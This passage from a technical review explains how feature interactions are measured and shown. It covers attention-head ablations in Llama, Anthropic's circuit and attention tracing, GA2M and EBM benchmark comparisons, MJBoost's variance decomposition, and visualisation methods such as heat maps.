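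Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word position to another. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle and end of the network, so each experiment had 96 features. They removed a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They measured it for 5,000 random subsets of the heads, which took about two and a half hours per experiment.

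When the results were then used to decide which heads to keep, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on 111 other questions than those chosen with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions are useful here because two heads may do the same job, so that only removing both does much damage.

Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The experiment's design may have created some of the interaction within layers. When Butler and colleagues removed heads, they scaled up the combined output of the others in that layer, doubling it if half were missing. The effect of one head therefore depended on how many others in its layer were present, which is an interaction. The scaling rule was the same in all layers, so it does not by itself explain why interactions were stronger in later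 ones. The study covers only one model and one school subject.

### Circuit tracing with fixed attention

Researchers at Anthropic instead followed information through the network step by step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) began with the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each word position separately. They trained a substitute for these parts with millions of components, of which only around a hundred are active at each position. Many components have a recognisable meaning, such as "this is inside an acronym". Anthropic calls the components features, but "internal features" avoids confusion with parts of the input.

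To explain one answer, Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph of how the active internal features affect each other and the output. They wanted these effects to be additive, so that the input to each feature would be the sum of the arrows leading to it. Attention makes this difficult because how much information a head moves from one position to another depends on the contents of both, so the two positions interact. They therefore recorded the attention pattern for the prompt and held it fixed, and did the same with the factors that keep the network's activations at a steady scale.

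With these fixed, the effects between internal features are exactly additive, up to the threshold at which each feature becomes active. But the graph then leaves out why the model moved information from one place to another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a strong arrow from "Sally" in the prompt to the answer, but not why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

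When Ameisen and colleagues used the substitute throughout an 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original model's for only half of the test prompts. For the graphs, they add a correction at each step so that the output exactly matches the original's for the prompt being studied. They acknowledge that the corrected version could still compute that output differently, so they changed individual internal features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The two generally agreed, with some deviations.

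### Attention scores as sums over pairs

Four months later, the same group added the missing interactions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from how a head calculates its attention scores. The query position is the one that receives information, and the key position is one that may provide it. The head multiplies a transformed version of the activations at one position by a transformed version of those at the other. If the activations at each position are a sum of internal features, multiplying out the brackets gives

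score = Σ over i and j of a_i · b_j · w_ij + remaining terms

Here a_i is the strength of internal feature i at the query position, b_j is the strength of internal feature j at the key position, and w_ij is a number that depends on the head. The remaining terms come from constants and from whatever the internal features do not capture.

Each term in the sum is a product like x1·x2, so it is zero if either internal feature is absent. With a baseline of zero, the term is the dividend of that pair. The score contains no interactions among three or more internal features, so a list of pairs describes all of it except the part that the internal features don't capture. This is unusual for a neural network. A single run is enough to calculate all the pairs.

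In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the internal feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from "Sally", but only where these heads used it to calculate their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended shows the difference between a main effect and an interaction. Some attention heads gave a higher attention score to any position with an internal feature for "correct answer", whatever was at the query position. This is a main effect, which comes from a constant on the query side. The score rose further if the query position indicated that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question, which is an interaction. Kamath and colleagues tested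 this account by weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

The sum explains a head's score for one position, but not how much attention that position receives. The head computes attention with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With only two positions, a score of 3 receives 95 percent of the attention if the other score is 0, but only half if the other is also 3. The attention to one position therefore depends on the scores of all positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs that lower a score elsewhere, but they have no automatic way to tell which of these mattered.

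The heads also interact with each other. To change the model's answer, Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head takes over. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. Such redundancy makes single-head scores misleading, and the list of pairs for any one head does not include it.

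Other researchers have developed similar accounts of attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of internal features. It treats each term as a rule, in which a combination of earlier words makes a particular output more or less likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the attention score into a few simple components, without needing a list of internal features in advance. Each component raises the score when the two positions match in some respect, such as belonging to the same category of meaning.

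A description of an attention head that fits one prompt may not fit the head in general. Kamath and colleagues named heads after their role in the example at hand, but expected that the heads might have other roles too. In 2026, Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for examining a head across many texts, partly because heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on the examples researchers study.

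## How much interactions matter in practice, 2013 to 2026

Measuring the interactions behind a language model's answer can take tens of thousands of runs and produces a longer list than single-feature scoring does. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much models rely on interactions. For data in tables, the simplest test is to train models limited to main effects, or to main effects and pairwise interactions, and compare their accuracy with that of unrestricted models.

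### Adding pairs to main effects

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, trained models with one curve for each feature and one surface for each selected pair:

f(x) = c + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

They called this a GA2M, an additive model of order 2. To choose the pairs, they first fit the main effects and then look for patterns in the remaining errors. Their method, FAST, splits the range of each feature in a pair at one point, which divides the data into four groups, and predicts the average error in each group. It tries different split points and ranks the pairs by how much the best split reduces the squared error.

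On 10,000 simulated cases with 10 features, FAST took about 10 seconds, while Additive Groves took almost a week. FAST ranked 10 of the 11 pairs that truly interact at the top. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed about a million cases to produce a fairly accurate ranking.

Lou and colleagues then compared four types of model on ten real datasets, using at most 1,000 pairs of features. The table shows each model's average error, where 1 is the error of the model with main effects only. A random forest averages many decision trees and can contain interactions of any order.

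| Model | Five regression tasks | Five classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| Main effects only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main effects and pairs | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On average, adding pairwise interactions to main effects closed nearly all of the gap with the random forest, though replacing straight lines with curves had already helped more. The benefit of pairs varied a lot between tasks. In letter recognition, they cut the error rate from 17.8 to 8.6 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the random forest. On a physics dataset, they reduced the error rate from 28.8 to 28.2 percent.

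Adding interactions raised the AUC only slightly in two medical applications that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One model predicted which of 14,199 pneumonia patients would die, and the other predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not.

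| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Main effects only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Main effects and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The pneumonia model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Even without those 10, it was more accurate than the random forest and the boosted trees. A more flexible model can represent more interactions, but it can also fit more noise, and with limited data the noise may hurt accuracy more than the interactions help.

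Yan and Tsaftaris (November 2026) also found a small gain in a study of falls. They used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Scotland, of whom 3.85 percent had a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, which predicts the time until an event, and explained it with SHAP. They then used the SHAP scores to improve a Cox model, the standard regression model for this kind of data. Their changes included interactions between age and each of stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and the use of loop diuretics, which are drugs that make the body lose water.

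The Cox model's C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 0.001 to 0.007. For every thousand pairs of patients, the model correctly predicts which patient will fall first in about four more pairs. Not all of the gain comes from interactions, because Yan and Tsaftaris also removed 15 features and allowed curved effects for four others. When they started from 409 features instead of 59, the gain was larger, from 0.713 to 0.722, although they added only two interactions and removed 304 features.

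Such averages can hide an interaction that is important for a few people. If two drugs are dangerous only in combination and 1 percent of patients take both, leaving out the interaction hardly changes the C-index, but the model will badly underestimate those patients' risk.

### Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The best-known GA2M today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves and surfaces from boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 15 other models on 51 datasets. The best neural networks did at least as well as boosted trees when each model was tuned and several versions of it were combined. On small datasets, pretrained networks did best. All these networks can contain interactions of any order, so the leading models were not restricted to pairs. But the ranking depends on how often each model beats the others,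 not by how much, so the differences in accuracy may be small.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built a different GA2M from smooth curves and their products. It did fairly well on a collection of 300 datasets, ranking 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. Models with only main effects did worse in their trials, while adding triples brought no significant improvement and took far too much computation. They describe these comparisons as initial experiments and give no figures for them, so they are only weak evidence against triples.

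Some comparisons favour the restricted models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM with four selected interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost, an unrestricted boosted-tree model, on a collection of regression datasets. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 datasets. Neither type was consistently more accurate. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features, but their advantage had shrunk over time. Most of the networks were basic, so the result is weaker evidence about the best current ones.

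Pairs can still make a large difference on a particular dataset. In the experiments in *BAM* (Koike, 2026), adding pairs to EBM halved its error in predicting bicycle rentals, from 99.8 to 49.4. This is probably because the effect of the hour depends on the day, since commuters ride at different times from people on a day off. On three classification tasks in the same comparison, pairs raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

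A simpler model may also cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues searched for regions of inputs that were hard to predict, removed them from the training data, and tested their GA2M and LightGBM, another unrestricted boosted-tree model, on them. R squared fell less for the GA2M on 18 of 22 datasets, with a median difference of about 0.12. The reason may be the GA2M's smooth curves rather than its restriction to pairs. Smooth curves can continue a trend where there is no data, while LightGBM's trees predict constant values there. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

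### What models lose by stopping at pairs

Comparing a GA2M with an unrestricted model does not show how much of any gap in accuracy comes from larger interactions, because the two models usually differ in other ways too. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, avoid this problem with a model that they can split exactly into main effects, pairs and everything larger. Their model, MJBoost, is a sum of units of the form

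g(φ1(x1) + φ2(x2) + ... )

where g and each φ are curves. If g is a straight line, the unit is additive. Otherwise g can tie all the features together, as the sine did in sin(x1 + x2). MJBoost adds the units one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. Because each feature enters a unit only through its own curve, the functional ANOVA terms require only simple one-dimensional calculations.

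Cheon and colleagues trained MJBoost on 35 regression datasets and measured how much of the variance in its predictions came from each part:

| Part of the model | Median share of variance |
|---|---|
| Main effects | 0.95 |
| Pairs | 0.057 |
| Larger interactions | 0.008 |

The shares can add up to more than 1 because the parts may be correlated. Main effects and pairs together reproduced a median of 99.2 percent of the variance. Removing the larger interactions raised the error on new data by a median of 4.1 percent, but by 252 to 1,981 percent on four datasets, including those on video transcoding times and the condition of a ship's propulsion plant.

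Removing a part of the model that accounts for little variance can greatly increase the error if the full model is very accurate. Suppose the larger interactions account for 0.8 percent of the variance in the outcome. If the full model leaves 20 percent unexplained, removing these interactions raises the unexplained share to 20.8 percent, and the typical error grows by 2 percent. If the full model leaves 0.01 percent unexplained, removing them raises the share to 0.81 percent, and the typical error becomes nine times as large.

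These figures exaggerate how much accuracy depends on larger interactions, because deleting terms from a finished model raises the error more than training without them. On data about the noise from aircraft wing sections, MJBoost had an error of 1.10 decibels. Keeping only its main effects and pairs raised the error to 3.41 decibels, but EBM, which was trained without larger interactions, had an error of 1.55. The functional ANOVA terms give the best pairwise approximation when features are independent. EBM fits its pairs to the actual data, where features may be correlated, so the pairs can partly make up for the missing larger interactions.

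Retraining gives a fairer estimate. On seven datasets, limiting each unit of MJBoost to two features raised the error by an average of 15.6 percent. Most of that came from two datasets, wing noise (65 percent) and the energy efficiency of buildings (32 percent). Allowing only main effects raised the average error by 75.7 percent, again mostly because of these two datasets.

Predicting house prices around Seattle is a more typical case. The error was 125,100 dollars with the model's main effects alone, 104,100 with pairs added and 100,200 with the full model. Interactions among more than two features seemed to matter less for classification, since MJBoost and EBM were about equally accurate on 32 two-class tasks.

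### How much interaction do trained classifiers contain?

A model can also contain interactions that do nothing for its accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg measured this with the average order of a model's dividends, weighted by their size:

average order = Σ |S|·|a(S)| / Σ |a(S)|

where a(S) is the dividend of group S and |S| is the number of features in it. They average the top and the bottom of the fraction over the data before dividing. For the single prediction "not good", with dividends of +2 for "good" and −4 for the pair, the result is (1·2 + 2·4)/(2 + 4) = 1.67. An additive model has an average order of 1.

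They compared an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar cases in the training data. The four datasets were small enough that they could compute every dividend. The additive model was fairly accurate on all four. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. But the amount of interaction varied widely between models and did not correspond to accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high average order and tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

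A model with a high average order can still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the similar cases. Dividends can also make a simple rule look complicated. For example, a model might return 1 if a text contains at least one of ten words of praise, and 0 otherwise. For a text with all ten words, each of the 1,023 dividends is +1 or −1, and the average order is about 5.

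### Do networks rely on only a few interactions?

If nearly all the dividends in a network were close to zero, an explanation could list the rest. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued that this is true of well-trained networks. In 2024 the group published a proof that the number of sizeable dividends stays far below 2^n under three conditions:

1. The network has no interactions above a certain order.
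2. Its average output does not fall as more of the input becomes visible.
3. Its output does not drop too sharply when part of the input is hidden.

With many features, the first condition rules out nearly all the possible groups. The example with ten words of praise meets the second and third conditions, but it has interactions of every order, and none of its dividends is zero. Zhang's group handles such cases with a separate kind of term for features that can replace each other, which reduces the whole rule to one term. Whether a network looks simple therefore depends partly on which terms an explanation may use.

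The theorem does not show that real networks meet its conditions, so each network and task has to be tested. The SPEX results fit the idea well for film reviews, but less well for questions that required counting or sorting facts. The variation that SPEX left unexplained on those questions could come from many small interactions, or from larger ones that it missed.

### Tables, text and biology

For many tables, a list of single-feature scores leaves out little. The recovery theorem guarantees exact scores for an additive model, and the models of Cheon and colleagues were nearly additive on most datasets. This is partly because people design tables so that each column, such as age or blood pressure, is useful by itself.

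A word or a patch of an image often has no fixed meaning of this kind. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions* (2026), divide the field by this difference and mostly cover methods for features that are interpretable by themselves. Tsang and colleagues argue that full explanations of modern networks must include interactions, because the networks depend on them for their accuracy. They give the example of a dog's ears, nose and eyes, which together support the label "dog". SPEX's advantage over single-word scores supports their argument for text.

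Research questions in biology are often about combinations. One score per drug, however accurate, cannot show which two drugs work well together against leukaemia. Similarly, separate scores for location and year cannot show that the effect of location depended on the year for the finches in the Additive Groves study.

The type of data is only a rough guide to how much interactions matter. Bicycle rental data come in an ordinary table, yet rentals depend heavily on pairs of features. A long film review may contain so many positive words that one score per word gives a good idea of the prediction. It is safer to check the model itself, for example by measuring how well the scores predict its output when features are missing.

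### Showing interactions to people

A main effect is easy to draw as a curve. For a pair, Lou and colleagues use a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the size of the effect. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 features and 10 pairs. Caruana and colleagues recommend a scrollable list sorted by importance, with the same vertical scale for all the curves so readers can compare them quickly. They also draw graphs for yes-or-no features, because some users are less comfortable with numbers.

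One of these graphs showed that the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. In the 1990s, a similar finding had led researchers to reject a more accurate neural network, because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns it contained.

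With the GA2M, a doctor can delete or redraw the asthma graph. This example is better evidence for additive models than for interactions, since the problem was visible in a main effect. Pairwise interactions would make the repair harder, because the doctor would also have to find and correct any heat map that included asthma, such as one with age.

Koike doubts that people can understand most of these pictures. The surfaces that EBM learns often have irregular contours and sudden jumps, which are difficult to compare with expert knowledge. Koike's alternative, BAM, allows each pair only one smooth hill or valley. A BAM with three of these can predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One hill raises the predicted chances of women in first class, and a valley lowers those of older passengers in third class. On the bicycle data, a BAM with 15 hills and valleys had an error of 66.0, compared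 with 99.8 for EBM without pairs and 49.4 for EBM with them. BAM therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that EBM gained from pairs. Koike bases the argument on the pictures and did not test whether people understand BAM's better.

Several curves can replace a heat map. Tsang and colleagues explain the idea for a regression with a product term, which one can rearrange as

w1·x + w2·z + w3·x·z = (w1 + w3·z)·x + w2·z

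The slope for x is then w1 + w3·z, so a plot can show one line for each of a few values of z. Cheon and colleagues plot predicted house prices this way. Enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 to its predicted price in the north of the county but $268,000 in the south. Most readers will find these lines easier to use than a coloured surface, though they show only the chosen latitudes.

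For single predictions, Bordt and von Luxburg draw a bar for each feature, with separate segments for its main effect and its shares of the interactions in pairs, triples and larger groups. The segments add up to the feature's Shapley value. For "not good", the bar for "good" would have a segment of +2 for the main effect and one of −2 for the pair, which would show why the score is 0. The chart stays the same width however many interactions there are, but it does not show which features interact. In a longer text, a reader would see that "good" loses 2 points through pairs but not that "not" is responsible.

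Every way of displaying larger groups of features involves this trade-off. Showing a three-way interaction takes a series of heat maps, one for each of several values of the third feature, and ten features form 120 triples. Enouen and Liu write that adding larger interactions to an additive model lets it represent any function but gradually makes it harder to interpret.

Chandan Singh, Murdoch and Yu tested their interaction explanations, which are trees of merging phrases or image regions, on a small group of graduate students. They asked the students to judge from the explanations which of two networks was more accurate, and reported that the trees helped. The students had experience in machine learning, so the result may not hold for doctors or loan applicants. A tree also shows only the groups that the algorithm merged, so it is much shorter than a full list of pairs.
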